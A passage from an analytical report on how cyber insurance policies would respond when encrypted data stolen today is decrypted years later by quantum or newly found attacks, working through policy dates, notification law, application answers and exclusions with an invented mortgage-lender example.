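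A company forced into an emergency replacement might therefore have a better claim than one following NIST's timetable, particularly if attacks had already begun. It would need careful records. GTE asked for the cost of its whole programme without separating out the part aimed at external threats, and Chertoff counted that against it. A bank in the middle of a planned upgrade would have to show how much extra the emergency had cost.

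Chertoff's fire example suggests that after an actual theft, an insurer might pay for the damage, such as the cost of notifying customers, but leave the bank to pay for the new encryption.

Insurers also argued that Y2K losses were not accidental. *Y2K the First Party Property Perspective*, by Cozen O'Connor, a law firm that represented one of GTE's insurers, explained that US courts require a loss to be accidental even when the policy does not say so. The argument did not always work, and Agid accepted that the Port's loss met this requirement. A planned encryption upgrade would be harder to call accidental, since the company chooses when to do it and roughly how much to spend.

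Even if a policy did cover planned upgrades, it would be poor value. Insurance works when many people pay a little and a few suffer a large loss. If 1,000 policyholders each need a $5 million upgrade, the insurer has to collect more than $5 million from each to cover the upgrades and its own expenses. The special Y2K policies came close to this, with premiums equal to most of the sum insured. GTE's managers seem to have understood this in 1996, when they listed five possible ways to fund their repairs and did not include insurance.

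## 4 December: which policy pays when stolen data is decrypted years later

On Friday 4 December, Hines (2026) advised brokers to ask about harvest now, decrypt later when their clients renew, in the summary line of the Insurance Business article *AI finds theoretical flaws in the encryption standard*. Whether a client can recover the cost of a delayed decryption depends largely on a few dates and definitions in the policy. Renewal is the right time to ask about them because a broker has little chance of changing them once the policy year has begun.

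According to the same line, eight technology companies urged clients to "upgrade again". This is misleading, because a client who took "again" literally might wait for a successor to ML-KEM. The companies wanted organisations to adopt NIST's existing post-quantum standards, which for most organisations would be the first such upgrade. Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing encryption, surveyed 30 senior security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. None was deploying post-quantum cryptography and two were testing it, Hinton reports. The sample is tiny, but the result fits what supervisors and trade bodies had found among banks. NIST has promised "a revised and more aggressive deprecation timeline" for the older methods.

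### What the lattice papers add to the risk

The papers add fairly little. *The Promise and Peril of Quantum Computing* (Argetsinger, 2024) had set out most of the coverage problem almost three years earlier. Argetsinger, a lawyer who specialises in recovering money from insurers, was writing about data encrypted with RSA and similar methods.

The lattice papers don't affect when a connection recorded in 2026 becomes readable if it used only an elliptic curve. If it used ML-KEM, they make it less certain that the recording will stay secret for several decades. But the attack is far from practical, so a client that has moved to ML-KEM has still removed most of the risk for its new traffic.

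The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have not published could matter sooner, but underwriters can't do much with them yet. The security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) points out that the companies have not disclosed whether an attacker would need a quantum computer or what an attack would cost.

### Three dates and four policies

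When stolen data is decrypted years later, at least three dates matter to an insurer: when the thief took the data, when the company found out, and when somebody sued. These may all fall within a year or so in an ordinary breach, but here they could be many years apart. Insurers differ on which must fall within the policy term.

Four published policy wordings show some of the range. Beazley's *Renewal Schedule* (2026) is for the British Kendo Association, which pays £138.88 a year including tax for a £500,000 limit. Cowbell's *Cyber Risk Insurance Policy* (2021) covered the town of Canton, Connecticut. CFC's *Cyber Proactive Response* (2025) is an Australian wording, and Chubb (2019) is a sample form for American businesses.

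| Policy | Cover for response costs, such as letters to customers | Cover for lawsuits over stolen data |
|---|---|---|
| Beazley, 2026 | Policyholder first discovers the breach during the term | Claimant first makes the claim during the term |
| Chubb, 2019 | A senior officer first discovers the incident during the term | Claim during the term, and incident on or after the retroactive date |
| Cowbell, 2021 | Policyholder first discovers the event during the term | Claim during the term, and discovery during the same term |
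| CFC, 2025 | Policyholder first discovers the event during the term | Discovery during the term, whenever the claim arrives |

Cowbell's liability clause is the hardest to satisfy. If a company discovered a theft in December and was sued in January, the discovery would fall in one policy year and the claim in the next. The company would depend on another clause, described below, to place both in the same policy year.

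Some insurers have gone further, with forms that require both the breach and its discovery to fall within one policy period, according to an older client alert from the law firm Reed Smith. The alert cites a median of 229 days between an intrusion and its discovery. With that delay, a company whose policy follows the calendar year would discover a 15 June theft on 30 January, a month after the policy ended. Such a policy could never pay for a theft discovered six years later.

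Coverage also depends on what counts as an incident. Beazley's definition of a data breach includes the theft of personal information, so copying encrypted customer files probably counts even before anyone decrypts them, although an insurer might argue that unreadable files are not personal information. Intercepted traffic is a harder case, because the definition concerns information in the care, custody or control of the policyholder, or of a third party for whose breach the policyholder is liable. Data crossing the public internet may not be in the custody of either. The company also might not know when the traffic was recorded, and without that date nobody can tell whether the theft came before or after a retroactive date.

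Some losses are not covered by these policies in any year. Argetsinger gives the example of an aerospace company that loses its own designs, and writes that no standard cyber policy would cover that loss, however large.

### An invented lender

Suppose a mortgage lender buys a new cyber policy every January. In June 2027 a thief copies 400,000 encrypted customer records, along with their AES key wrapped with RSA. In September 2033 the thief decrypts the records and offers them for sale, and the lender finds out within days. Customers sue in March 2034.

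The lender's costs are as follows:

- $400,000 in 2033 for investigators and lawyers
- $1.2 million in 2033, or $3 a customer, for letters, a call centre and credit monitoring
- $1.2 million from 2034 to defend the lawsuit
- $3.2 million to settle it

That totals $6 million. If the lender notices the theft in 2027, it also spends $300,000 that year on an investigation. It doesn't send breach notices then, because US state breach-notice laws exempt encrypted data.

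Each policy has a $5 million limit for all losses in the year and a $100,000 retention for each incident. It covers response costs if the lender discovers the incident during its policy year, and lawsuits if the claim is made during that year. The retroactive date applies to both. If the lender gives notice of an incident that might lead to a claim, the insurer treats any later claim as if it were made on the day of the notice. The policy excludes incidents that the lender knew about before the policy year began.

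| What happened | Policy that pays | Insurer pays | Lender pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the theft, and the retroactive date is 1 January 2020 | 2033 | $5.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Nobody noticed, and the lender changed insurer in 2030 with a new retroactive date | None | Nothing | $6.0 million |
| The lender noticed in 2027 and notified its insurer | 2027 | $5.0 million | $1.3 million |
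| The lender noticed in 2027 and told nobody | None | Nothing | $6.3 million |

### Nobody noticed, and the retroactive date is early

This lender discovers the theft in September 2033. The theft happened after 1 January 2020, and the lender had no earlier knowledge of it to conceal, so the 2033 insurer pays even though the crime took place six policies earlier.

When the lender reports the breach in the autumn of 2033, it should also report that customers may sue, because the lawsuit will not arrive until the following policy year. The insurer then assigns the lawsuit to the 2033 policy, and the lawsuit and the response costs share one $5 million limit. The lender pays the $100,000 retention and the $900,000 above the limit.

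Suppose instead that the policy used Cowbell's liability clause and the lender forgot to mention possible lawsuits. The 2033 policy would pay $1.5 million for the response but nothing for the lawsuit, because the lawsuit came after the policy ended. The 2034 policy would not pay for the lawsuit either, because the lender discovered the theft in 2033. The lender would have to pay $4.5 million itself. Some insurers have closed this gap. According to a summary of Beazley's terms (2021), notice of a suspected breach also counts as notice of circumstances that could lead to a claim, provided it arrives within 30 days of the policy's end.

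Insurers have mostly anticipated that the lender might try to keep the lawsuit separate and use the fresh limit on its 2034 policy. PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Commercial Cyber Product Replaced Part Two* (2021) describes a standard American form that groups incidents and claims arising from the same facts and dates them all from the earliest. CFC's wording similarly allows a single limit for claims with one original cause. The dating rule does not move the loss back to 2027, because nobody had discovered anything or made a claim then.

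### The lender changed insurer in 2030

The new insurer set the retroactive date at 1 January 2030, the day its first policy began. Argetsinger writes that this is common, though insurers sometimes choose a date a few years earlier. The records left the lender's systems in June 2027, before the retroactive date, so the new insurer owes nothing, even though the lender was unaware of the theft.

The old insurer's last policy ended on 31 December 2029, before the lender discovered the theft or anybody sued. Many policies offer an extended reporting period, which gives the policyholder more time to report after cover ends, but it would not help much here. Cowbell's terms for Canton allowed 60 days automatically, then up to 36 months more for 150% of the annual premium, or about $32,000 on the town's premium of $21,396. On the same terms, the lender's extension would have run out around 1 March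 2033, six months before the records went on sale. Cowbell also refused the longer extension to anyone who had bought replacement cover, as this lender had.

CFC's optional extension covers an event discovered during the extension only if the event first occurred during the policy that has just ended. For this lender that would be the 2029 policy, but the theft happened in 2027.

The result could be quite different if the new insurer used other wording. Chubb's sample form applies the retroactive date to lawsuits, but its main clause doesn't apply it to response costs. A lender with that form could recover $1.5 million and would pay $4.5 million itself. Another wording from Beazley applies the date to response costs too, so the lender would again recover nothing. Cover under CFC's privacy clause depends on when the policyholder discovers the event, so a lender that switched to that wording,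 with no retroactive date added, could recover the full $5 million.

The lender could also argue that the decryption was a new incident. Beazley's data breach covers unauthorised disclosure as well as theft, and the lender would say that nothing was disclosed until somebody could read the data in 2033. CFC's list of cyber events also includes a "compromised key attack". I think the insurer has the stronger argument under most wordings, though no court has yet had to decide. Chubb's clause, for example, depends on when an incident *first* occurs. Cowbell's *Looking Ahead* (2026) is a marketing article, not a contract, but it suggests how an insurer might see the matter. It describes the exposure as starting when somebody accesses the information, rather than when they use it.

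Negotiating the date in 2030 would be much simpler. Ordinary buyers have obtained early dates. Sidlesham Parish Council's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025) has an unlimited retroactive date for a premium of £308.26 before tax, and Canton's liability cover extended to all prior acts. With either term, the lender would have recovered $5 million. Its broker would need to check the policy's attachments as well as the front page, because insurers can add the restriction separately. A Canadian policy from Beazley (2024), for example, lists a "Retroactive Date Endorsement" among its amendments.

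Argetsinger expects insurers to become more reluctant to sell cover without a retroactive limit as more encrypted data is stolen. If he is right, a company that already has an early retroactive date should be cautious about giving it up for a cheaper policy.

### The lender noticed in 2027 and notified its insurer

The 2027 policy pays $200,000 towards that year's investigation, after the retention. Six years later the lender claims on the same policy again, which has $4.8 million left. It covers the letters because the lender first discovered the breach in 2027, and the lawsuit because of the notice. The lender pays $1.3 million of the $6.3 million total. Changing insurer in 2030 would not affect this, whatever retroactive date the new insurer chose.

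Writing a notice that will still cover a claim made seven years later is difficult. Cowbell's policy required a written notice describing the incident, the parties, the injury that had resulted or might result, and how the policyholder learned of it. If a lender wrote only "encrypted files copied, no customer impact", its insurer could later argue that the notice did not cover customers' claims. The notice should say that the thief may decrypt the files in future and that customers may then claim.

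A phone call counts as notification under some policies but not others. CFC's wording accepts a call to its incident response line, while Cowbell's policy expressly said that using its consultation service did not count. If an IT manager called the helpline in 2027, heard that encrypted data was nothing to worry about, and closed the file, the lender would probably have preserved its cover under CFC's terms but would not have done so under Cowbell's.

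An insurer might also reject the notice as too speculative, since Cowbell's clause covers incidents that "may reasonably give rise to a future Claim" and nobody will be able to read the records in 2027. The lender has a stronger answer than it would have had a few years ago, because after the NSA's warning of December 2026 a court could hardly call later decryption fanciful.

Even a perfect notice ties the lender to the limit it bought in 2027. If legal and other costs rise by 5% a year, $5 million will cover in 2034 what about $3.6 million covered in 2027. The lender may have doubled its limit by then, but its later policies exclude an incident it already knew about. The claim also depends on the 2027 insurer still being solvent and on someone at the lender remembering that the notice exists.

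CFC's privacy clause avoids some of this because it covers any lawsuit arising from an event discovered during the policy term. The lender must report the theft on time but doesn't have to give separate notice of future claims.

### The lender noticed in 2027 and told nobody

Staying silent about the theft might have seemed sensible, because the thief could not read the files, the law did not require notification letters, and a report to the insurer could have led to awkward questions at renewal. In 2033, the decision ends up costing the policyholder $5 million.

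The 2027 policy has expired, and its reporting deadline passed long ago. Cowbell's policy allowed 90 days from discovery. The 2033 policy does not cover the letters because the lender first discovered the theft in 2027, and the 2034 policy excludes the lawsuit because the lender knew about the theft before the year began.

A lender that had stayed with one insurer might avoid the exclusion, but its claim would still fail because Cowbell and CFC also require the policyholder to have discovered the event during the policy year in question. Their exclusions depend on what the policyholder knew before the start of its first policy in an unbroken series with them, which CFC calls the continuity date. If the lender had bought its first policy in 2024, the exclusion would not apply to a theft it noticed in 2027.

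The lender would have a better chance with a lawsuit clause like Beazley's, which requires only that the claim arrive during the term. If the exclusion for known incidents also ran from a 2024 continuity date, the 2034 policy might pay $4.3 million, provided the lender had not concealed the theft in a renewal application. Under Cowbell's terms, a material omission that a senior officer knew about could void the policy.

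A clause in CFC's policy lets a policyholder report an incident late if it failed to do so earlier "through error or oversight only" and has stayed with CFC since. CFC then pays up to the lower of the old and new limits, and may deduct whatever the delay cost it. The clause would cover a report that somebody forgot to send, but not a board's decision to keep quiet. A lender that honestly believed encrypted data could not lead to a claim, and so did not report the incident, falls between these cases. It made a mistake in some sense, but it chose not to report, and I would not want to rely on the clause.

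Which policy pays may also depend on who noticed the theft. Chubb's response cover depends on discovery by one of a few people, including the chief executive, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. If a technician saw unusual copying in 2027 and told none of them, the lender could say it first discovered the incident in 2033. CFC's definition of "you" includes ordinary employees, so under its policy the technician's knowledge could count as discovery in 2027.

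Cowbell's exclusion also applies to matters that the policyholder "reasonably should have known" could lead to a claim. Public warnings about delayed decryption help a lender defend an early notice, but as they become more common, a lender that gave no notice will find it harder to plead ignorance of the danger.

### Pricing one year at a time

The insurer has the same timing problem. Cyber insurers are used to short delays. Hinton reports that Coalition, for example, expects claims from the recent PHP2Shell break-ins to arrive weeks after the attacks.

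With an early retroactive date, each new policy also covers undiscovered thefts from previous years. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone copies the lender's records unnoticed. By January 2033, thirteen years after the retroactive date, the chance that at least one thief has a copy is about 12%. If a suitable quantum computer appears that year and thieves decrypt one in ten of the stolen collections, the insurer's expected cost rises from zero the year before to about 12% × 10% × $5 million, or roughly $61,000.

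Nobody knows which year that will be, which is one reason IBM's Buselli had seen no way to price the risk. An insurer could spread the cost by charging a little extra every year from now on. But the lender might leave for a cheaper competitor in 2030. The new insurer would then take on the risk, unless it set a new retroactive date, while the old one kept the extra premium. Charging for a distant loss would also make an insurer look expensive next to competitors that don't.

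The one-year term gives the insurer a good deal of protection. If code-breaking computers seem close in 2031, it can raise the price for 2032, move the retroactive date or change the wording. Argetsinger expects insurers to do some of this, and notes that average cyber premiums rose by 50% in 2022 after ransomware losses. An insurer that sells a multi-year policy gives up that freedom. Keyfactor's security chief, Chris Hickman, has heard that more insurers are asking about post-quantum readiness when they write such policies, though he has not seen the question himself.

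Insurers cannot raise the price of cover for incidents that policyholders have already reported. If the brokers who read Insurance Business persuade 500 clients to report past thefts of encrypted data, and each client's policy has a $5 million limit, their insurers will have up to $2.5 billion of possible claims on old policies. Most would probably never be paid, but the insurers would have to decide how much money to hold in reserve for them, perhaps for a decade.

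### Many thefts, one policy year

The larger worry is accumulation, where one event affects many policyholders at once. Argetsinger wrote that a general failure of encryption would do this on a far larger scale than even the largest ransomware events.

Discovery and claims-made triggers, which are usual in cyber policies, make this worse by putting all the losses in the policy year when the victims find out. Thieves may copy data from different companies in 2024, 2027 and 2031. If the policy in force on the day of each theft had to pay, the losses would be spread over many policy years.

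An insurer with 1,000 policies like the lender's, each costing $40,000 a year, collects $40 million a year in premiums. On the assumptions above, about 122 of those policyholders have had data copied by January 2033. If thieves decrypt a tenth of the collections that year, the insurer can expect to pay about $61 million, which exceeds its annual premiums even before any ransomware claims. If they decrypt half, it can expect to pay about $306 million, or more than seven years' premiums.

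The losses could instead arrive slowly over many years, giving insurers time to react. The first quantum computers will be scarce, and their owners will have to recover keys one at a time. One key would open all 400,000 of the lender's records, because the lender protected them together, but recorded web connections generally have separate keys.

A weakness that ordinary computers could exploit would remove most of these limits. Anyone who had stored suitable data could start decrypting it as soon as the method leaked, without waiting for access to a rare machine. If I were an insurer, I would worry about this case most, and the two AI companies have not said whether their undisclosed findings could lead to it.

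Ferhat Dikbiyik of Black Kite told Hinton that service providers "concentrate many organizations' data in one place", so one stolen collection could produce claims from hundreds of policyholders. Argetsinger worried more about attacks that shut down a large cloud provider and interrupt its customers' business. He thought insurers might stop covering such interruptions, partly because an insurer can check its own policyholder's encryption but not every supplier's. Delayed decryption would not normally interrupt anyone's business, since the thief is reading old copies. The costs would come from notification letters, investigations and lawsuits.

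Cowbell's Prime One policy, which has explicit quantum cover, is for American organisations with annual revenues of $250 million to $1 billion and has limits of up to $10 million, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Cowbell's *Prime One Overview* says the quantum cover includes the compromise of encrypted data. In *Quantum Computing Incident Coverage* (2026), Cowbell promises that policyholders will not be caught out by "silent or ambiguous policy language".

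Explicit quantum cover would settle whether decryption by a quantum computer is an insured event. It might not help the lender that changed insurer in 2030, whose problem was timing. A broker offered this cover should still ask whether it applies to data stolen before the policy began, and whether the policyholder must discover the theft and receive the claim in the same year.

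## Notice, application questions and exclusions at renewal

A policy may not pay for a delayed decryption even if the dates are right. State law may not require the notification letters that the policy covers, and an exclusion or a wrong answer on the application can defeat the entire claim.

### When the law requires a letter

Hinton reports that every US state requires companies to tell people when somebody steals certain kinds of personal data, and that all of these laws exempt encrypted data. Some states withdraw the exemption if the thief also gets the key. California requires notice if an outsider has acquired both the encrypted data and the key, and the company reasonably believes the key could make the data readable, according to the *US State Breach Notification Chart* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

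These rules are based on the assumption that a thief who wants to read the data will steal the key. IAPP's *A quantum of context* points out that someone who harvests data to decrypt later does not need to steal the key.

In the example of the mortgage lender from the last section, a thief copied 400,000 customer records in 2027, along with an AES key wrapped with RSA. The thief cannot unwrap the key that year, so the lender probably does not have to notify its Californian customers, and its insurer has no compulsory notification costs to pay. The policy can still pay for an investigator and for the lawyer who advises that no notice is due.

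By 2033 the thief has the key, and California's breach-notification law probably applies. Since January 2026 it has required companies to write to the people affected within 30 days of discovering a breach. If the lender noticed the theft in 2027, it is unclear whether the 30 days start again when the thief becomes able to read the data.

Elsewhere, the lender might never have to send notices. One state statute, quoted by the law firm Foley, withdraws the exemption for encrypted data only if the key "has been breached together with the information". Read literally, this does not cover a thief who works out the key six years after stealing the data. A court might well reject that reading, but an insurer whose policy covers only legally required notices could use it to avoid paying for letters in that state.

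Hiscox's *Cyber Coverage Part* (2019), a sample American policy form, largely avoids this problem because it also covers letters a company sends voluntarily, provided that Hiscox agrees in writing first and the company uses a supplier from Hiscox's list. The form's definition of a data breach makes no exception for encrypted data, so in principle the lender could write to its customers at Hiscox's expense in either year. A broker whose client holds long-lived records should look for similar wording.

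EU privacy regulators have dealt with later decryption more directly. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), a company may not have to report a breach of well-encrypted data while the key is safe, but must report it if the key is later compromised.

A contract can also require notice where the law does not. Summit Law's *Quantum Computing and Data Security* suggests that businesses consider adding encrypted data to the notification clauses in their contracts. A payroll company that accepts such a clause would have to tell its clients about a theft of encrypted data in 2027, and might also have promised to pay for their response. Hiscox's form covers some promises of this kind, but before a business signs such a contract, its broker should check that its own policy does too.

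### Whether to tell people anyway

Keyfactor's Chris Hickman thinks companies should tell people when their data is stolen, even if it was encrypted. He told Hinton that lawmakers wrote the breach laws when harvesting data to decrypt years later "didn't seem realistic", and that the laws need to evolve. Keyfactor sells products for the post-quantum transition, so it could benefit if companies had to disclose thefts of encrypted data. But his argument has some force, because people cannot change their medical history, and a few years' warning would give them time to take what precautions they can.

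One argument against sending the letters is that they would not yet serve their purpose. Dempsey writes in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource* that breach laws arose mainly to alert consumers to watch for identity theft and financial fraud. A customer who learns in 2027 that a thief might read her file in 2033 has nothing to watch for yet. The monitoring that usually comes with the letter would also end too soon. Hiscox's form covers one year of credit or identity monitoring unless the law requires more, so monitoring that began in 2027 would end about five years before anyone could read the data. People who receive many letters about unreadable data may also start to ignore the ones that matter.

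Abolishing the encryption exemption would not guarantee notice in every state. According to the IAPP chart, Alabama requires notice only if the breach is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm, and Arizona excuses a company from giving notice if it finds substantial economic loss unlikely. A company could argue that a breach of unreadable data is unlikely to cause either.

Early letters to customers could also leave less insurance money for a later lawsuit. If the lender notified its insurer in 2027, all its costs would count toward that year's $5 million limit. Writing to 400,000 customers in 2027 as well as 2033 would cost another $1.2 million and raise the lender's own share of the costs from $1.3 million to $2.5 million, unless the early warning reduced the later claims.

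A narrower reform seems more promising. Bradley's *A Practical Guide to Understanding Quantum Computing’s Potential Threat to Encryption* (2025) suggests that legislators may come to distinguish between encryption that a quantum computer could break and encryption that should resist it. The lender would then have to give notice in 2027 because it had wrapped its key with RSA, while a company that lost AES-256-encrypted files but no copy of the key would not. The lattice papers suggest why a legislature that named ML-KEM in the exemption would need a quick way to remove it.

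Another option is to notify an official instead of the customers. Alaska already requires a company to notify the attorney general in writing if it decides that a breach is unlikely to harm anyone. If states extended this rule to stolen encrypted data, a company could create a dated record of the theft without sending 400,000 letters.

### Whether insurers are asking

Hickman had heard of insurers asking about post-quantum readiness for long-term policies, but had not seen the question on an application or at renewal. A month earlier, Bob Maley of Black Kite said several insurance customers had shown immediate interest.

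Both accounts may be accurate. An insurer that uses Black Kite can check an applicant's public systems without asking the applicant anything. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from international bodies for central banks and insurance supervisors, describes a general move from fixed questionnaires towards outside ratings and automated scans. Hickman also said he mostly hears the technology side of these conversations, and that some may take place with legal or compliance teams.

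A company may therefore get a score for its encryption without being asked about it. The score could be too high if a cloud provider supplied the protection, or too low if the company had upgraded only its internal systems. At renewal, a broker could ask what the insurer's scan found and correct any mistakes.

Suppliers face the question more often. Hickman said customers ask about post-quantum support almost every time they vet Keyfactor as a supplier, and that governments, banks and telecommunications companies are ahead of others, largely because of regulation. Currat and colleagues write that insurers use published security standards, including NIST's, to decide what to ask and require. Insurers could therefore add questions to their application forms once NIST publishes its promised new dates for retiring RSA and elliptic curves.

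Many applicants would have little post-quantum work to report. None of the 30 security leaders in Keyfactor's survey was deploying post-quantum cryptography, and Hinton reports that half thought the risk was real but that they still had time. Four thought the risk was serious and close, and twelve felt no urgency and had no money for the work.

The research platform Wynter ran the survey online, among business professionals who volunteer for such studies. Keyfactor calls the results directional rather than representative and did not say which countries the respondents came from. Even with a random sample of 30, a result of 50% would be consistent with a true figure of about 31% to 69%, and a result of zero could still mean that roughly one organisation in ten was deploying the new methods. The survey took place before the NSA's advisory of 2 December, and Hickman expects fewer people would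 now say they have time.

Of the fifteen respondents who were very concerned about "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks and expected significant risk within five years, ten still thought they had time to begin.

### Mosca's test with numbers

Mosca's test is one way to check that belief. If the data must stay secret for *x* years, the upgrade takes *y* years and a code-breaking machine is *z* years away, the organisation is late when *x* + *y* is greater than *z*.

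Published dates can supply two of the numbers. In March 2026 the insurer AXA XL said that insurers and their clients had around ten years to prepare, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber insurers and clients have decade to prepare* (2026). Four years is a reasonable target for the upgrade, because a planned US procurement clause will require federal contractors to comply with post-quantum standards by 31 December 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Twin Executive Orders Seek to Spur Quantum Leap in Technology and Cybersecurity*. The secrecy periods below are illustrative.

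| Data | Years it must stay secret (*x*) | *x* + *y*, if the upgrade takes 4 years | Machine in 10 years | Machine in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card details | 3 | 7 | In time | 2 years late |
| Commercial contracts | 7 | 11 | 1 year late | 6 years late |
| Payroll records | 10 | 14 | 4 years late | 9 years late |
| Health records | 25 | 29 | 19 years late | 24 years late |

If somebody has been copying a company's data all along, each year the company is late puts another year's worth of data at risk. If the machine arrives in ten years, the company with commercial contracts risks only the data it sends in the last year of its four-year upgrade. It could avoid this by finishing in three years.

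The hospital's 19 years of at-risk records cover the four years of the upgrade and the 15 years before it, because a record it sent in 2012 must stay secret until 2037 and the machine arrives in 2036. The hospital cannot catch up by upgrading faster, because that would protect new records but not any that a thief already has.

If significant risk arrives within five years, as ten respondents expected, a four-year upgrade would be soon enough only for data that stops being sensitive within a year. These respondents may have assumed a shorter upgrade, but large organisations rarely replace their encryption that quickly.

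An underwriter could use the test to compare applicants, though it doesn't account for whether anyone has copied the data. The undisclosed weaknesses have also made *z* less certain than it was in November.

### When a wrong answer voids a policy

Insurers use applicants' answers to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. If an answer was false and the truth would have changed that decision, a US insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means returning the premium and treating the policy as if it had never existed. The policyholder then loses every claim under it, including claims unrelated to the answer. In many states, an insurer can rescind even if the false answer was an honest mistake.

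In the best-known cyber example, the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, in 2022. The company had said on its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack that May, Travelers alleged that the company had protected only its firewall this way, not its servers or other systems. The two sides settled in August by agreeing to rescind the policy, so the court never ruled on the allegation.

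A question about post-quantum encryption could easily lead to the same kind of mistake. A retailer whose website runs through Cloudflare might honestly answer yes, even though the link from Cloudflare to the retailer's own server still uses only an elliptic curve. Maley told Hinton that questionnaire answers are "aspirational more often than they are false", because people describe the security programme they think they have. An insurer that later checked could still hold such an answer against the company.

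The retailer would be safer saying that its public website supports hybrid key exchange as of a given date and that it has not yet checked its internal connections. It should also be careful about promising to finish an upgrade by 2029, especially if the insurer wants to make that promise a condition of cover.

British law is less strict about honest mistakes. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer that would have offered the same terms at a higher price can reduce the claim in proportion. If it charged £40,000 and would have charged £50,000, it pays 80% of the claim. It can still refuse the whole claim if it would never have sold the policy.

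### Thefts by foreign governments

The first code-breaking machines will probably belong to governments, so exclusions for state-backed attacks deserve the closest reading. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting businesses at Lloyd's of London, publishes several model clauses. Its *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025) defines a cyber operation to include a state's use of computers to copy information. That definition covers a foreign intelligence service copying a bank's encrypted files.

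Outside a war or the immediate preparation for one, the No. 4 clause excludes the loss only if the operation does major harm to a country's essential services, security or defence. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) uses the same definition of a cyber operation in its strictest clause. That clause, however, excludes losses from any such operation, according to Jenner & Block's *The state of the insurance market for cyber incidents*. The definition in Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) covers disrupting, manipulating or destroying information but does not mention copying it.

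| Clause | Does copying data count as a cyber operation? | Would it exclude a peacetime theft by a state? |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Market Association, strictest version | Yes | Yes |
| Lloyd's Market Association, No. 4 | Yes | Only if a country suffers major harm |
| Munich Re | Not mentioned | Probably not |

Under the No. 4 clause, the mortgage lender would probably keep its cover. Its customers would suffer if a foreign state published their records, but the country's financial system would keep working. A defence contractor is more likely to lose its cover, because a state that decrypted its files could damage national security.

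The delay between theft and decryption makes the war provisions hard to apply. Suppose a state copies data in 2027, decrypts it in 2033 and goes to war a month later. The theft was hardly part of the "immediate preparation" for that war. The insurer might argue that the decryption was, but it would have to show that a state decrypting its own copy on its own computers was carrying out a cyber operation.

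The insurer would also have to prove who was responsible. The No. 4 clause leaves the burden of proof with the insurer and allows both sides to rely on reasonable evidence, including a government's formal accusation. Six years after a theft, the victim may have deleted the relevant logs. The thief may also have sold the data to someone else, in which case the insurer would need to establish whether the loss arose from the state's operation or the buyer's crime.

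Courts have given little guidance on these clauses. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* describes how a New Jersey court refused to let insurers use a war exclusion against the drug company Merck, which had claimed $1.4 billion for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. That exclusion was in a property policy and predated the Lloyd's clauses, which expressly refer to cyber operations, so policyholders cannot count on the same result. Currat and colleagues note that courts may not yet have tested the newer language.

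### Many victims of the same weakness

Some insurers also limit or exclude cover for losses that affect many policyholders at once. Houston Casualty Company's *Widespread Event Exclusion* (2026) applies when related hacking attacks affect 150 other customers with the same cover, and those customers discover the attacks, or should have, within 90 days of the first discovery. Attacks are related if they share an attacker, a method, a vulnerability or an affected supplier. The exclusion does not apply to the policy's cover for identity theft expenses.

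If thieves began decrypting data stolen from many companies, the insurer could argue that RSA was the shared vulnerability. A policyholder could answer that the hacking attack was the original break-in, and that different thieves had broken into the companies in different ways over several years. The form was presumably written with faster attacks in mind, and either reading seems possible.

The number of victims is just as uncertain. In the last section's example, about 12% of policyholders had lost data without knowing it by 2033. An insurer with 1,000 such policies would have about 122 victims, too few to reach the threshold. One with 10,000 policies would have about 1,225. If thieves decrypted half of those collections and the victims found out at a steady rate over a year, about 150 would know within the first 90 days. Cover for several hundred companies might then depend on whether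 one or two of them should have noticed sooner. No policyholder could work this out in advance, since it depends on the insurer's other customers.

Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* instead defines a systemic event as one that happens through a single act. A single theft from a cloud provider that held many companies' data might qualify, but separate thefts over several years would not seem to, even if the thieves later used the same method to decrypt everything. *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management* (2021), from the Chubb company Westchester, lets the insurer set separate limits and retentions for widespread events, so a policyholder may get a smaller payment instead of none.

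### Old software and weak security

Insurers have also tried to avoid paying for losses that better security would have prevented. In 2015 Columbia Casualty sued to recover a $4.125 million settlement it had funded for Cottage Health, a California hospital group, after patients' records became accessible on the internet. The insurer relied on an exclusion for failing to maintain the security measures described in the application. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the exclusion applied, because the policy required mediation first.

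The parties might disagree about which year's security standards apply to harvested data. RSA was ordinary practice when the thief copied the lender's records in 2027, but by 2033 NIST will have been discouraging it for some time. The lender should be judged by the standards of 2027, though these are already rising. Whiteford's *Quantum computing is a present tense governance issue* says government timetables influence what counts as reasonable security even for companies they do not bind. A company's use of RSA would be much harder to defend if the theft happened in 2032.

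Westchester's more precise endorsement for neglected software gives full cover for 45 days, after which the policyholder bears a growing share of losses from software it has not patched. A Chubb factsheet ties the 45 days to flaws listed in a public database that NIST maintains. A company cannot fix RSA's weakness against a future quantum computer by installing a patch, so the clause probably would not apply to that weakness today.

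That could change if somebody published one of the undisclosed weaknesses. The database covers more than programming errors, and it already has an entry for the weakness of SHA-1. If a similar entry started the 45 days for a method that banks use everywhere, most banks would need far longer to replace it. A bank with this endorsement should ask for wording that limits the endorsement to flaws that a supplier has released a patch for.

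The upgrade may lead to losses long before any decryption does. Hinton reports that from 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser plans to stop trusting certain certificate authority keys that use the P-256 elliptic curve. Visitors to a site that depends on one of those keys will see a full-page warning. An online shop that missed the change could lose a good deal of business and might struggle to claim for the loss. Hiscox's form covers income lost through an unplanned outage of the policyholder's computer system, but the shop's system would still be running. The form also excludes the cost of upgrades.

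### What insurers did in response

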